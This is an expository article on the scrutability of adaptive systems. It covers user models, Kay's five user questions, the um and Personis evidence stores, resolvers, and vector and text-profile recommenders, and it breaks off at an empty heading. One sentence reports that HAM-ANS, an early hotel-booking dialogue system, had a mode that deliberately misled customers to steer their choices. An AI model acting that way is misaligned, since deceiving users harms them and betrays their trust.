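# Scrutability of intelligent systems: the questions users ask about what a system knows, would do and does for others

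## What scrutability means and how it became a design goal

A system is scrutable if a user who makes the effort can find out what it "believes" about them, why it acts as it does, and how to change that. In this field, a system believes that someone likes jazz if it stores or computes a value to that effect and acts on it. The term entered computing through research on software that adapts to each user, above all the work of Judy Kay and her group at the University of Sydney, who have written about scrutable models since the 1990s. Their early examples were teaching programs and personalised news. The same concern now arises with services that recommend films or products, and with chatbots that remember earlier conversations.

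### User models and adaptation

*Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) explains scrutability through an invented reader, Jane, who opens a personalised electronic newspaper called Mynews. The program has to select the news most likely to interest her and, when several reports cover the same issue, choose the one she would prefer. She may like a particular critic's music reviews, for example, or one syndicate's European coverage. To make these choices, the program needs a model of her interests. Kay defines a "user model" as any individual, dynamic and explicit model that a system holds about its user. It can represent the user's beliefs and other attributes as well as preferences.

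In *Applying user modelling to human-computer interaction design*, a paper from the early 1990s, Benyon and Murray count stored personal data as a user model only if the software can use the data when it interacts with the person described. A personnel database, for example, is not a user model if the software cannot draw on its facts about employees when dealing with them. A designer's assumptions, such as that users can type or handle a mouse, do not count either, because the program has no access to them, even though such assumptions shape every program.

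Of Kay's three conditions, explicitness fits today's systems least well. Benyon and Murray already knew of programs that moved a command up a menu the more often a person chose it. These programs kept only a record of usage, which was tied to one application and, in their words, "unavailable for scrutiny". Many recommenders and chatbots today infer things about a person without storing them in a separate record. A definition that excluded these systems would miss the hardest cases, so it is better to define a user model broadly as the information a system holds or infers about one person and uses to adapt to them. An adaptation is then any difference in the system's behavior that results from its user model. For example, a story on Jane's front page is an adaptation if Mynews would not have put it there with a different model of her.

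Customisation differs from adaptation in that the user changes the settings by hand. Benyon and Murray object that this gives people another set of functions to learn. Adaptation spares them that work, but an interface that changes without the user asking can confuse and unsettle people who have learnt to expect consistency.

### Why seeing the data is not enough

Two of Jane's questions for Mynews concern her supposed liking for Flipper films and for the music of Carr-Boyd, an Australian composer. Kay argues that to answer these, Jane needs both the value of the relevant part of the user model and a record of the processes that produced that value. She might discover that she had rated several Flipper films and other children's films about animals, mostly very highly, and that an online service had passed her orders for such films to the model. Another question requires an explanation of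 the model's vocabulary, such as what the label "Carr-Boyd" refers to. Others can't be answered from the user model alone, because the answers also depend on the mechanisms that control the newspaper.

Suppose Mynews let Jane download all the ratings, orders and clicks it had recorded about her. She could not learn from the file that the program had inferred a general taste for animal stories from a handful of film ratings, or that this inference had pushed an election report off her front page. A list of raw records contains the evidence, but it doesn't show what the program believes on the basis of that evidence or how those beliefs affect its behaviour.

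In *Learner Control* (2001), Kay makes a similar distinction for teaching software, where the user model is called a learner model. Some tutoring programs of the time had a "skillometer", a small display of the student's progress towards each learning goal. Kay considers it a good first step because it shows the goals and how the program rates the student against them. But it belongs to a single program, gets little space on the screen and gives only limited access to what is behind the display. A scrutable learner model takes the same idea furthest, letting its owner see both the model and the processes that contributed to its conclusions.

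Later definitions put more weight on the user's power to change the models. Jeromela (2022), in *Scrutability of Intelligent Personal Assistants*, defines scrutability as the user's ability to actively study the models and modify them to tune the personalisation. Sources differ slightly on the term's origin. Jeromela (2026), in *Scrutability of Proactive Intelligent Personal Assistants*, a doctoral thesis from Trinity College Dublin, credits Kay with the initial definition in 1999, while *Learner Control* cites a 1996 paper by Kay for the idea of a scrutable model.

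A learner model may be large and cover many subjects, so Kay asks for tools that give a broad overview, other tools for inspecting details, and help with the terms the model uses. In her example, a pupil exploring a model of their mathematics finds an entry called "minuend", the number from which another is subtracted. A pupil who does not know the word cannot understand that part of the model, let alone control it. This problem is common because learner models often have to represent things that a typical learner has no word for.

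One recent design for recommenders tries to avoid the vocabulary problem by writing the user model in ordinary language, as a text profile that the user can read and edit. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022), a program first turns a person's ratings, reviews and viewing times into a summary of limited length, then ranks the candidate items from that summary. If Mynews worked this way, it would select Jane's news using the same text that she read. The gap between belief and behaviour would narrow but not close, since she would still have to take on trust how the program got from the summary to the ranking.

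### The five questions

The most compact account in the literature of what users of a scrutable system should be able to find out is a set of five questions. The questions appear in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* by Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), researchers in human-computer interaction in Munich and Bayreuth. They attribute them to *Creating personalized systems that people can scrutinize and control* by Kay and her long-standing collaborator Bob Kummerfeld (2012). Eiband and her colleagues reviewed 222 papers on helping users to understand intelligent systems, and expressed each paper's assumptions about its users as questions those users might ask. The table gives the five questions for scrutability, each with a short name and an example made up for Jane.

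| Name | Question | What Jane might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Why question | Why, or how, did the system do X? | Why does a film review lead my front page? |
| Knowledge question | What else does the system think I know or do not know? | Which interests does Mynews ascribe to me? |
| What-if question | What would the system do if I did Y? | What would I get if I stopped rating children's films? |
| Other-people question | What does the system do for other people? | What is on my neighbour's front page today? |
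| Control question | How can I tell the system what I want or do not want? | How do I get rid of the film news? |

The exact wording of the five questions matters little. The reviewers routinely turned statements into questions. For example, they turned a passage about how fair participants think a system is, and how far they think they can control its outputs, into "How fair and controllable is the system?" They also word the control question in two ways, one about what the user wants and the other about what the user wants to know. It makes sense to read all five broadly. The knowledge question comes from teaching software, where the user model mostly records what a student knows, but for a newspaper or a chatbot it has to cover the system's assumptions about what the user wants or is.

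A more serious reservation is that researchers do not always elicit such questions from actual users. Eiband and colleagues make this point and name Kay and Kummerfeld's article as one example. The list therefore describes what designers think people should be able to ask, and does not yet show how often anyone wants to ask these questions.

The questions also differ in what the system needs to answer them. The contents of the user model are enough to answer a question about what the system knows. A why question also requires the history of those contents and some account of the mechanism that acted on them. To answer a what-if question, the system has to run under hypothetical conditions. Kay describes how a student using teaching software could change the learner model to represent a far more knowledgeable person, then watch how the program's simulated teachers and fellow pupils behave.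 The student would then need a reliable way to undo the changes.

Jane could use the same trick to partly answer the question about other people, by changing her model to that of a reader who likes football and seeing what Mynews would show. She would still have to guess what her neighbour's model contains, and Mynews might treat the two of them differently for reasons that no user model records, such as where they live or a trial of a new layout. Even complete data about herself would therefore not tell her what Mynews shows her neighbour.

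Teaching research made an early version of the comparison. Kay cites work by Susan Bull and Paul Brna, "What does Susan know that Paul doesn't?", in which students gained access to each other's models. She also describes a system by Frank Linton and colleagues that compared an employee's model with those of similar colleagues, to help the employee choose what to learn next. In Kay's telling, Jane goes beyond comparing models to how differently a system treats people when she wonders what a different user might see and whether she is missing out.

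### Scrutability and its neighbours

Researchers use several other words, often interchangeably, for the aim of making systems understandable. Eiband and colleagues compared eight of them, listing for each the typical questions, what users want, and what part users play in getting an answer. Four of the eight are easy to confuse.

| Term | Typical questions | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutability | The five questions above | Gains access to the user model and controls it, with "real effort" |
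| Intelligibility | Why did the system do X, and why not Y? What would happen if conditions changed? | Inquires actively into the system's workings |
| Explainability | Why does the system think that I want X? Should I trust this prediction? | Receives information |
| Transparency | From which data and by which steps does an output arise? How did the developers build the system? | Receives information |

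The why question appears in all four rows, and intelligibility also shares the what-if question with scrutability. The control question is similar to one from end-user debugging, a fifth term in the review, where users ask how to tell a system why it was wrong. Scrutability differs from the other terms because it concerns the user model, while they cover any part of the system, and because its users put effort into getting answers and can act on them. Only the scrutability row contains the question about other people. The closest question elsewhere, under accountability, is how fair a system's decisions are.

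A system can therefore have one of these properties without another. A label such as "because you watched Flipper" makes a system explainable to the extent that it explains a recommendation, but the system is not scrutable if the viewer can neither inspect nor change the belief behind the label. Similarly, a newspaper could open its user models completely without disclosing who built it, how, and with what aims, which are also concerns of work on transparency.

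The review also sorts questions by the user's frame of mind. A utilitarian user wants to reach a practical goal, an interpretive user wants to make sense of an experience with the system, and a critical user asks about norms, ethics and law. Eiband and colleagues classify the knowledge, what-if and other-people questions as interpretive, though they acknowledge that the same question can come from different motives in different settings. The interpretive label seems too narrow for the other-people question, because someone who asks whether other customers see lower prices or better jobs is also raising a point about fairness.

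Their table shows how researchers in human-computer interaction had used the terms up to about 2021. They say they are not trying to redefine the terms, their examples overlap, and most of the papers they drew on came from one source, the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, so the boundaries between the terms are approximate.

Later authors move away from the "real effort" in the review's quotation from Kay and Kummerfeld. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* requires that scrutinising be easy enough, and bring visible improvements quickly enough, to motivate people to do it. Jeromela likewise looks for investigation and control that are "effort-efficient". None of these works sets a threshold for acceptable effort, although the choice affects which systems count as scrutable. If any amount is acceptable, the term means very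 little, because even a system that buries its user model under many menus qualifies, but if the effort has to be small, hardly any system with a large model will qualify.

### The reasons for the goal

Scrutability took shape as a design goal in education. Early teaching programs imitated human tutors and were, in Kay's description, complex, sophisticated and very probably inscrutable. By 2001 researchers had begun to say "learners" instead of "students", and they expected learners to take charge of their own progress. Kay thought it inconsistent to give people that responsibility and then expect them to put up with an incomprehensible system that manages their learning. The learner model had also become separate from any one program. Many tools could use it, and Kay foresaw models that would span decades of a person's development. An error in such a model could carry over from one program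 to the next.

The first reason on her list is that people should have access to personal information about them and control over it. This is a claim of right that holds whether or not anyone learns better as a result. She returns to it at the end of the article, where she says the learner model is the part of a teaching system where control is essential, because it lasts, serves many tools and holds private information. In the newspaper article Kay calls it the strongest reason that users should be able to *feel* in control, which is a weaker standard than being in control. Switches that do nothing might produce that feeling, so a test of scrutability has to measure what the controls change as well as how satisfied people are with them.

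Kay found support in the European data protection directive of 1995, since replaced by the General Data Protection Regulation. On her reading, the directive required a service that uses personal data for customisation to provide the data in an intelligible form, along with any available information about their source. This would answer the knowledge question and part of the why question. Jane would get her ratings and the name of the film service that supplied her orders. She would not learn what Mynews would do if her ratings were different, or what it does for her neighbour.

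Another reason to make a user model scrutable is that users can then correct its errors. Critics had complained that adaptive systems infer too much from too little information, and Kay replies that an open model lets users check the result. Her reply is most convincing for tastes and intentions, which users know best themselves. It is less convincing for knowledge, because students can rate themselves too high or too low, as Kay grants, and anyone who controls a model can fill it with falsehoods. Her remedy is to keep the sources separate, so that the system can distinguish beliefs based on what users volunteered from beliefs based on watching them solve problems. A program can then decide how far to rely on each, an approach that Kay's group built into its Personis software.

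Kay also argues that programmers become more accountable when they know that learners will have access to the model. A developer who expects people to read the entry "poor at fractions" and ask where it came from has a motive to make sure it has a decent basis. If that is right, openness could do some good even when few users ever look at the model. The argument is plausible, but Kay offers no evidence for it.

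For learning itself, she cites earlier research which held that an accessible model may help students reflect on what they know and plan what to study next. She presents these benefits as expected, and says that researchers have "much to learn" about building such systems and that only rigorous evaluation can establish whether the benefits occur.

Kay also presents arguments against scrutability. Scrutable software costs more to build, and commercial developers have reason to spend their effort on bright animated displays instead. More choice puts more load on learners and may even distract them from learning; she mentions the size of the preference files in Microsoft Word. Some people would rather have a teacher take charge, and for them the extra machinery is "bloatware". She answers that people should be able to take control when they choose, even if they look at their model only at the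 end of a piece of work or leave it alone for very long periods.

That answer is hard to refute, because if a design can succeed even when users ignore the model for long periods, figures showing that hardly anyone opens it are weak evidence against the design. Researchers can still test whether people who do look find the right answer and manage to change what they meant to change.

### The hunting objection

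One objection to adaptation itself is the problem of "hunting", which Benyon and Murray trace to work on adaptive interfaces in the 1980s. A system changes its behaviour to suit the user just when the user has adjusted to its previous behaviour, so the user has to learn a new interface. Kay describes the two-sided form, in which the user tries to model the system, but the system keeps changing because it is trying to model the user.

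With Mynews, this might happen when Jane wants more music news. She has noticed that opening a story brings more of the same kind, so she begins to open music stories she doesn't want to read. Mynews raises its estimate of her interest in whichever composers those stories happen to feature, and rearranges the page. Her rule of thumb now predicts the page less well, so she tries another tactic. The program treats that as new evidence about her tastes, so her tactics and its model of her both keep changing.

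West was an early coaching program that watched students play a game and decided when to offer advice. Kay reports that some users stopped playing the main game and made moves to explore how the system worked. She uses this example to show that people always have some indirect control over a program, whether or not its designers give it to them. The example also bears on hunting, because a move made to test the program looks the same in the record as a move made to win. A learner model that doesn't distinguish the two will misjudge the player's skill.

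An open model is meant to break the circle by giving the user another source of information. Jane can read the program's estimate of her interests instead of deducing it from the front page. She can also correct the estimate directly instead of staging clicks, so her ordinary reading is again evidence of what interests her. Kay claims only that access to the model helps learners appreciate the system's goals, and that this "may be useful" against hunting. She cites no experiment in which opening a model reduced hunting.

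Openness still leaves half of the circle in place, because the system keeps adapting. If the model shifts with every click, what Jane read this morning may be out of date by the afternoon. Benyon and Murray say that a system should adapt at natural breaks in the work. They consider it a major unresolved problem whether the system alone should control the change or whether user and system should agree on it. Scrutability helps with agreement, because people can only consent to a change they can see, but it does not determine when the change should happen.

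Conversational software has made timing a concern again. *Relic and Gumi* (2026), which presents a design for agents that maintain a long-term relationship with a person, cites the classic work on scrutable user models and argues that its demands are harder to meet when the model shapes the behaviour of a perceived social partner. A wrong memory can feel like misrecognition and a hidden inference like manipulation, and even a correct memory can feel invasive if the agent brings it up at the wrong moment. The design therefore extends inspection and correction beyond facts about the user to safety signals, limits on the agent's behaviour and decisions about what it brings up during a conversation. Jeromela reaches a similar position for assistants that act on their own initiative and deal with other people on the user's behalf. The thesis treats scrutability as a capacity of the whole system,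 whereas earlier work treated it as a set of requirements on the model. It adds that users should be able to understand and control how the assistant's features may affect their self-concept, their social relations and the effort required of them.

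## Systems built to answer the questions

A program can answer questions about its behaviour only if its designers have kept the parts that the answers depend on. Some notation makes it easier to say which parts those are. Write the output as

y = f(x, u), where u = r(E).

In Mynews, the newspaper from Kay's example, x is the day's supply of stories and y is Jane's front page. E is the stored evidence about her, which consists of ratings, film orders, clicks and anything she has told the program. The resolver r is a rule that turns this evidence into values, such as "likes animal stories: 0.8", when part of the newspaper needs them. Those values make up the user model u, and f is the mechanism that uses them to choose stories.

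| Question | What the system has to supply |
|---|---|
| Why question | A trace from y back through f, u and r to the items in E that mattered |
| Knowledge question | u and E |
| What-if question | f(x′, u) for a different input, or f(x, r(E′)) for different evidence |
| Other-people question | f(x, u′), where u′ is someone else's model |
| Control question | A lasting change to E or u |

Jane might ask what Mynews would show her on a day without an election. To answer, the program changes the input but not its model of her. If she asks what it would show had she never rated a children's film, the program has to remove those ratings and run the resolver again before it chooses the stories. A program that keeps u but discards E can answer only the first question, because it has no record of which ratings went into which value.

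The question about other people is harder to answer because u′ belongs to somebody else. Mynews could not show Jane her neighbour's page without revealing something about the neighbour, but it could run f on an invented reader, or on an average of many readers, without exposing anyone's data.

A system that answers the control question can still undo the user's correction. Suppose Jane finds the value 0.8 for animal stories and lowers it to 0.1. If Mynews recomputes u from E every morning, the value will be back at 0.8 the next day. To make the change last, the program has to add her correction to E as evidence the resolver is built to follow, or store the corrected value and stop the resolver from overwriting it.

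### How um and Personis store evidence

Kay's group built its software around E. Its toolkit for programmers, um, dates from 1990. Kobsa's survey of the field, *User Modeling* (1993), describes um's user models as text files sorted by subject into directories. Each entry names something the user may or may not know, with separate lists of information for and against the assumption. um leaves the weighing of the two lists to whichever program reads the entry.

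Kobsa's later survey, *Generic User Modeling Systems*, adds that um records the source, time and type of every piece of evidence. The five types are observation of the user, activation of a stereotype, the firing of a rule, input from the user, and something the system has told the user. A stereotype here is a set of default assumptions about a group of people. For example, a hospital database might assume that anyone who asks questions like a nurse knows the technical terms nurses know.

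Kay (1994), in *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling*, describes two substantial uses of the toolkit, in coaching programs that helped people learn more about their text editor and in an adviser that filtered a database of films. Both came with tools for viewing the user model, so that users could help keep it correct. Kay's experimental results suggest that the user model was associated with users learning more. This association does not distinguish the benefit of being coached from the benefit of seeing the model.

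um was, in Kobsa's judgement, more a library of functions for application programmers than a component in its own right. Personis, a later framework from the Sydney group, makes the model independent of any application. Personis' *Introduction*, part of the software's documentation, states the principle from the user's side: "I own my model", and I control what goes in and what goes out. The model is a tree whose branches are called contexts and whose leaves are called components. A component holds all the evidence about one attribute, such as a preference, a belief, a location or a goal. The sequence runs as follows, using an example from Personis' *Application Program Interface*.

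1. A contacts program, to which Alice has given access, "tells" the model that her first name is Alice.
2. Personis attaches the time, the registered name of the program and the type of evidence, here "explicit". It appends the item to the list in the component "firstname".
3. Personis draws no conclusion until a program "asks" for the value of the component.
4. When one does, a filter selects the evidence that this program may see.
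5. A resolver interprets the selected evidence and returns a value. The asking program may choose a resolver from those allowed or accept the default, which in this example goes by the most recent item.

The group calls the two parts of this process accretion and resolution. A resolver can be a trivial rule or a sophisticated statistical model. Personis keeps dated evidence, so it can also answer questions about the past, such as where it estimated Alice to be on a given day or how her taste in music has changed. An owner can export any part of the model with all its evidence, which answers both parts of the knowledge question by showing what the system knows and the evidence behind it.

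Carmichael, Kay and Kummerfeld, in *MyPlace*, applied the same method to a building full of hidden sensors. When a Bluetooth sensor detects Bob's phone, the system records the event in its models of the phone and the sensor without interpreting it. If someone then asks where Bob is, the system checks which devices he carries and which sensors have detected them. They value the approach partly because the system does not have to interpret every signal as it arrives.

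They also describe a new student, Jenny, whose phone identifies her as she walks towards an electronic notice board. The board changes to show items for new postgraduates, which disturbs her because she doesn't know how the system detected her. Her classmate Fred carries no such device and never learns that the board could have helped him. The record of sensor readings contains the answer to Jenny's why question, but nothing has prompted Fred to ask one. MyPlace was meant to help both by showing people which sensors and services surround them. A security manager first removes whatever the person is not allowed to know about, and the person's own device then selects what is likely to interest them.

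### Where Personis stops

The Personis documentation lists "Why did the system adapt that way?" among the questions Personis is designed for, but Personis alone can answer only part of it. Personis holds E and the resolvers, but f belongs to the application. Once a newspaper has received the value 0.8 for animal stories, Personis has no record of what the newspaper did with it. Other questions in the documentation fit the design better, such as what music the system thinks the user likes, and why it thinks so.

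One feature of Personis does bring a little of f into the model: a program can attach a rule to a component, and Personis checks the rule whenever new evidence arrives there. If the resolved value matches a pattern, the rule adds evidence to another component or contacts an outside website. The command that lists a context's contents also lists these rules, so a careful owner could discover that a change of location triggers a message to some service. The owner would still have to ask the service what it does with the message.

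A system can even use a correct user model against the user. Kobsa mentions HAM-ANS, an early dialogue system for booking hotel rooms, whose non-cooperative mode deliberately misled customers to influence which rooms they took. A misled customer who inspected the model might still have found every preference recorded accurately.

### One user, several values

Most user-modelling software of the time tried to keep its assumptions about the user consistent. GUMS, which Tim Finin published in 1986, tested each new fact by trying to prove its opposite from existing assumptions, and reported any conflict to the application. If a fact contradicted the stereotype being used for the user, GUMS switched to a more general one. UMT worked out every consistent set of assumptions, then used preference rules to select one as the current user model.

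Personis takes the opposite view, which its documentation puts as "Embrace inconsistency, multiple interpretations!" The contradictory items stay in the list, and different programs may draw different conclusions from them. The same evidence about location can resolve to "room 123", to "at work" or to a latitude and longitude. A more exact way to write the user model is therefore

u = rₐ(φₐ(E)),

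where a is the program that asks, φₐ is the filter that determines what it may see and rₐ is the resolver it uses. Time matters as well, because E grows.

The question "what does the system believe about me?" may thus have no single answer. The program that displays the model is also one of the programs that query it. If it uses the default resolver while the newspaper uses another, Jane will see a value that had no part in choosing her front page. To answer her properly, the display has to use a particular program's filter and resolver, and name that program.

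Whitaker and Kay's *Location and Activity Modelling in Intelligent Environments* shows how a weighted resolver works in practice. Their system, ULAP, used a lightweight version of Personis to model where people were and what they were doing. It was intended for a smart office door that could tell visitors whether the owner was nearby, at a seminar or at home. ULAP adds up the weight of the evidence for each possible answer and returns the answer with the most weight. It also reports a "consistency", which is the winning weight divided by the total. If 180 equally weighted items of evidence support location A and 20 support location B, ULAP returns A with a consistency of 90%. If 20 locations have ten such items each, it returns one of them with a consistency of 5%.

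The same evidence can support different answers, neither of them wrong, depending on how detailed the question is. Suppose the weight of evidence is 40% for Boris's office, 35% for the seminar room next door and 25% for his home. A program that queries which room he is in gets "office" at 40%, while one that queries only whether he is at work gets "yes" at 75%.

Whitaker and Kay acknowledge that consistent evidence can still be inaccurate. A single item of evidence gives a consistency of 100%, however unreliable the sensor, so they report the amount of evidence alongside it. They had wanted to compare ULAP's answers with the truth and asked people to log their real locations, on paper and on hand-held computers, but people forgot to keep the logs or found the reminders too irritating. The evaluation, with data on 32 users, therefore measures consistency instead of accuracy. One academic,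 shown a graph of how consistent the evidence was for each hour of the week, could pick out their regular activities, including a weekly research seminar. This is only one person's reaction, but it suggests that a plain summary of evidence can be meaningful to the person it describes. It would also be informative to a stranger, which is a reason to filter answers by who asks.

The same work tested whether data about a group could substitute for data about an individual. Grouping honours students made predictions more consistent for most hours of the week, but grouping tutors on one course did not usefully improve them, because the tutors taught at different times. Predictions made this way are awkward to explain. If a student with no sensor data asked why the door shows her as being in the laboratory, the true answer would be that other students are usually there. Her own E is empty, so the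 explanation must use records about people whose movements she may have no right to see.

### A worked example: who knows recursion?

Suppose a component in a programming student's model is called "knows recursion", recursion being the technique of defining a procedure in terms of itself. It contains four items of evidence, in this order:

| Evidence | Direction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype: second-year students usually know it | For | 0.3 |
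| The student says "I know recursion" | For | 0.9 |
| Failed quiz | Against | 0.7 |
| Failed quiz | Against | 0.7 |

A tutoring program uses a resolver that divides the weight of evidence that a student knows recursion by the total weight of evidence. The weight in favour is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 and the weight against is 1.4, so the value is 1.2/2.6 = 0.46. The program skips the introductory lesson only if the value is above 0.5, so the student gets the lesson. The student finds it tedious, opens the model and states once more that they know recursion. The weight in favour rises to 2.1 and the total to 3.5, which makes the value 2.1/3.5 = 0.60, and the program skips the lesson.

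The student has learnt nothing about recursion in the meantime. The resolver counted the same claim twice because nothing in it recognises a repetition. Other programs that read the same component would have drawn other conclusions, both before and after the second statement:

| Program and its resolver | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor that counts everything | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Tutor that counts only the student's latest statement, plus the rest | 0.46 | 0.46 |
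| Help system that uses only the latest item | 0 | 1 |
| Exam planner that counts only quizzes | 0 | 0 |
| Study-group finder with no access to quizzes | 1 | 1 |

All five rows are valid interpretations of the same list. A screen that showed the student "0.60" without naming the program that uses that value would mislead them about the other four programs. The last row also shows how filtering affects accuracy. The student may have good reason to withhold quiz results from a study-group finder, but the finder then receives only evidence in the student's favour.

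Given this evidence, the answer to the why question is that two failed quizzes outweighed one statement and a stereotype. The what-if question needs only arithmetic. If the student had passed the second quiz, the weight in favour would have been 1.9 and the value 1.9/2.6 = 0.73, enough to skip the lesson. The student also needs to see the threshold, because a rise from 0.46 to 0.60 changes what the tutor does but a rise from 0.60 to 0.73 does not, and the student cannot tell this from u alone.

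The student's control over the tutor is also fragile. One more failed quiz brings the value to 2.1/4.2, exactly 0.5, and the introductory lesson returns. That may be right for knowledge, but if the component were "wants to see introductory lessons", the resolver should not let later clicks override what the student said. The choice of resolver therefore determines how much weight a user's correction carries.

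### Kobsa's objection

Recursion is an easy case because it is a single component with four items and a name the student knows. Kobsa doubted that openness would work for general user models, which would contain far more assumptions, most of them trivial and low-level. Systems also tended to store these assumptions in a formal language that is hard to turn into ordinary English, such as modal logic, which can represent what people believe or want.

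His own software, BGP-MS, is an example. If the system declined a user's request, BGP-MS recorded that both sides now believed that the user wanted the thing and that the system did not want it to happen. These statements can be nested, as when the model holds what the user believes about the system's goals. A single conversation could produce dozens of them, and although each may be correct and useful to the program, a person would gain very little from reading them.

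In the guidelines at the end of his survey, Kobsa recommended that users be able to inspect their models and, if necessary, change them. He also wanted users to be able to switch user modelling off, which in the notation means asking for f with an empty u. He doubted that this would always be possible, because some systems need a model of the user to hold a coherent conversation.

Kay asks for overviews, detailed views and help with vocabulary. These amount to a reply to Kobsa, although she does not present them as one. By 2001 she reported that her group was building interfaces that gave overviews and detailed views, including visual overviews of large models. The group was also extending scrutability from the model into applications, through scrutable hypertext and a scrutable teaching strategy. A later section covers the experiments on its Tutor systems.

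Her tools address the part of the objection about language better than the part about triviality. An overview groups entries by topic, but Jane wants to know which entries affected her front page, and that depends on f. A program could find out by changing each entry in turn and checking whether y changes. For a model with 5,000 entries this takes 5,000 extra runs, which is feasible for a simple newspaper. But trivial assumptions often matter only in combination. Two weak signs of an interest in sailing may together put a regatta on the front page when neither would alone. Testing every pair takes about 12.5 million runs, and testing larger combinations is infeasible. So a system with a great many small assumptions may be able to show them all but not briefly explain why it did something.

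### When there is no model to open

By the time Kobsa published his second survey in 2001, vendors were advertising some 50 tools for personalising websites. He found that commercial systems often adapted directly to users' actions without representing the interests or knowledge that might explain those actions. A shop could offer customers a book because of what they had clicked on, without recording anywhere that they liked history. Personalization Server, however, used rules to assign people to groups and to make assumptions about individuals from how they moved around a website.

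Developers had practical reasons for working straight from behaviour. Kobsa points out that people's choices of music, books, clothes or restaurants are hard to reconstruct by step-by-step reasoning because they depend on vaguer things such as taste and lifestyle. Developers found collaborative filtering more useful. It matches a customer's purchases, ratings and clicks with those of other customers, and predicts the next choice from what the most similar people chose. Web shops also needed to adapt within a customer's first, short visit, which left little time to build a detailed model.

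Collaborative filtering changes what an explanation has to contain, because the output depends on evidence about everyone else as well as evidence about Jane. If a thousand strangers rated some films overnight, she could get a different page tomorrow without having changed or deleted anything, and her own data, however complete, would not explain the difference.

Many recommenders go a step further and learn a vector for each user, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers, along with a vector for each item. To score an item for a user, the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Training adjusts all the numbers until the scores match people's past behaviour. A tiny version with two numbers shows why such a model is hard to open. Let Jane's vector be (2, 1), and take three stories:

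| Story | Vector | Score for Jane |
|---|---|---|
| Flipper film review | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Concert review | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Election report | (1, 1) | 3 |

The scores depend only on how the vectors lie relative to one another, so the individual numbers have no fixed meaning that a label could express. For example, rotating every vector by a quarter turn changes (a, b) to (−b, a). Jane's vector becomes (−1, 2), the film review (0, 1), the concert review (−1, 0) and the election report (−1, 1). The scores are still 2, 1 and 3, so the recommendations are identical, but Jane's first number, which might have been read as an interest in films, has changed from 2 to −1. Some training methods do single out particular directions, but these may not correspond to ideas that people have a word for.

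Editing the vector is no easier. Suppose Jane wants no more Flipper, and the program lowers that score from 2 to 0 by making the smallest possible change to her vector, which becomes (0, 1). The concert review stays at 1, but the election report falls from 3 to 1, although she said nothing about politics, because its vector overlaps with the film's. With a hundred numbers and a million items, almost any edit has such side effects, and nobody can list them in advance. The next round of training will also recompute her vector from her clicks and may undo the change. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a chosen property from numbers like these. A later section describes what probes achieve for language models.

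One early system falls between the two kinds of model. Kobsa describes a personal news server by Jennings and Higuchi (1993), a small neural network that learnt from articles the user had found interesting. Its nodes stood for words, and its links reflected how often the words occurred together. A reader could therefore have understood a single node, but the choice of articles depended on all the links together, which are much harder to understand. Kobsa reports that the selections were satisfactory for many users, despite the lack of a readable explanation.

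### Recommenders built on readable models

Another approach still learns from behaviour but restricts the result to a form that people can read. Mahmoud (2021) takes this approach in *Towards Scrutable Decision Tree-based User Model utilising Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning*, a thesis from Trinity College Dublin. Mahmoud argues that machine learning can predict what people do but cannot model the people themselves, so they should contribute to the model, and that they can do so effectively only if they understand how it behaves. A decision tree suits this purpose because it reaches each result through a series of yes-or-no tests. If Mynews used one, Jane could follow the tests that led to a film review, which might check whether the story is about film, whether it mentions animals and whether it is shorter than a page. The other branches would show her what would have happened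 if an answer had been different. However, Kobsa's objection also applies to a tree with thousands of branches.

In 2019, Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan proposed a model that attaches a person's preferences to sets of items, such as films that share a label, whereas an ordinary recommender uses ratings of single items. Set-based preferences can make a recommender easier to control. If Jane has rated eight animal films highly but has lost interest in them, she may have to revise most of those ratings in an item-based system, but only one preference in a set-based system.

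A simplified version with made-up weights shows how much such a change affects. Suppose the model records that Jane likes films about animals (+2) and dislikes children's films (−1). A film's score is the sum of the weights of the sets it belongs to.

| Film | Score | Score after Jane deletes "likes films about animals" |
|---|---|---|
| Flipper, a children's film about an animal | 1 | −1 |
| Wildlife documentary | 2 | 0 |
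| School comedy for children | −1 | −1 |

The scores of the two animal films change, but the school comedy's score does not. Jane could have predicted this from the statement she deleted, but she could not predict the effect when the program altered her vector. The statements also answer a why question directly, because the score is just their sum. The method's weakness is its labels. If she likes films in which very little happens, and no set of films has that label, no statement can describe her taste and she cannot correct the model. Her eight ratings may also fit several sets equally well, such as films about animals, films set at sea and films from the 1960s. The program has to choose among them, and a wrong choice will look as definite on the screen as a right one.

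Text profiles remove the fixed list of labels. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposed a design in which the resolver writes a short description of the person, such as "slow films, ideally set by the sea, with no talking animals", and the system uses it to rank items. Jane can ask a what-if question by editing a copy of the text and running the ranking again, and she can try out a different sort of reader in the same way. Kobsa's translation problem largely disappears because the model is in ordinary language from the start.

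His complaint about numbers of trivial assumptions raises a related question about what the summary leaves out. The text has a limited length, so two people with different histories can get the same description, and the program must then treat them alike. In principle, this can reduce accuracy but not improve it, because the text is computed from E and a perfect ranker with access to E could do anything that a ranker with only the text can do. Real rankers are not perfect, and a summary that discards accidental clicks may help one of them. Each system therefore has to be tested to find out whether there is a loss and how large it is. The usual offline test hides some of each person's ratings, has both rankers order the remaining catalogue, and counts how many of the hidden favourites each places near the top.

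Such a test cannot show whether editing works, because recorded histories contain no edits. An editing test has to change a sentence in the profile and check whether the items concerned move in the intended direction, whether unrelated items stay where they were, and whether the change survives the next update. The last check matters because a program that rewrites the profile from Jane's clicks each week can restore the sentence she removed. A safer design stores her edit in E with its source and date, as Personis would, and applies it to each new summary.

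Designers may also try to recover lost accuracy by letting the ranker use a learned vector alongside the text. The more the ranker relies on the vector, the less control the user has. Suppose the final score is the average of a text score and a click score, and Jane edits her profile to say she is tired of Flipper. The film's text score drops from 0.9 to 0.1, but its click score stays at 0.9, so its average falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A rival film with a text score of 0.4 and a click score of 0.3 averages 0.35, so Flipper still comes first. If the text counted for 80% of the score, Flipper would fall to 0.26 and the rival, at 0.38, would overtake it. Jane's profile and edit would be the same in both cases, so she could tell the systems apart only by comparing the rankings before and after her edit.

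## Surveys and interviews on what people want to ask

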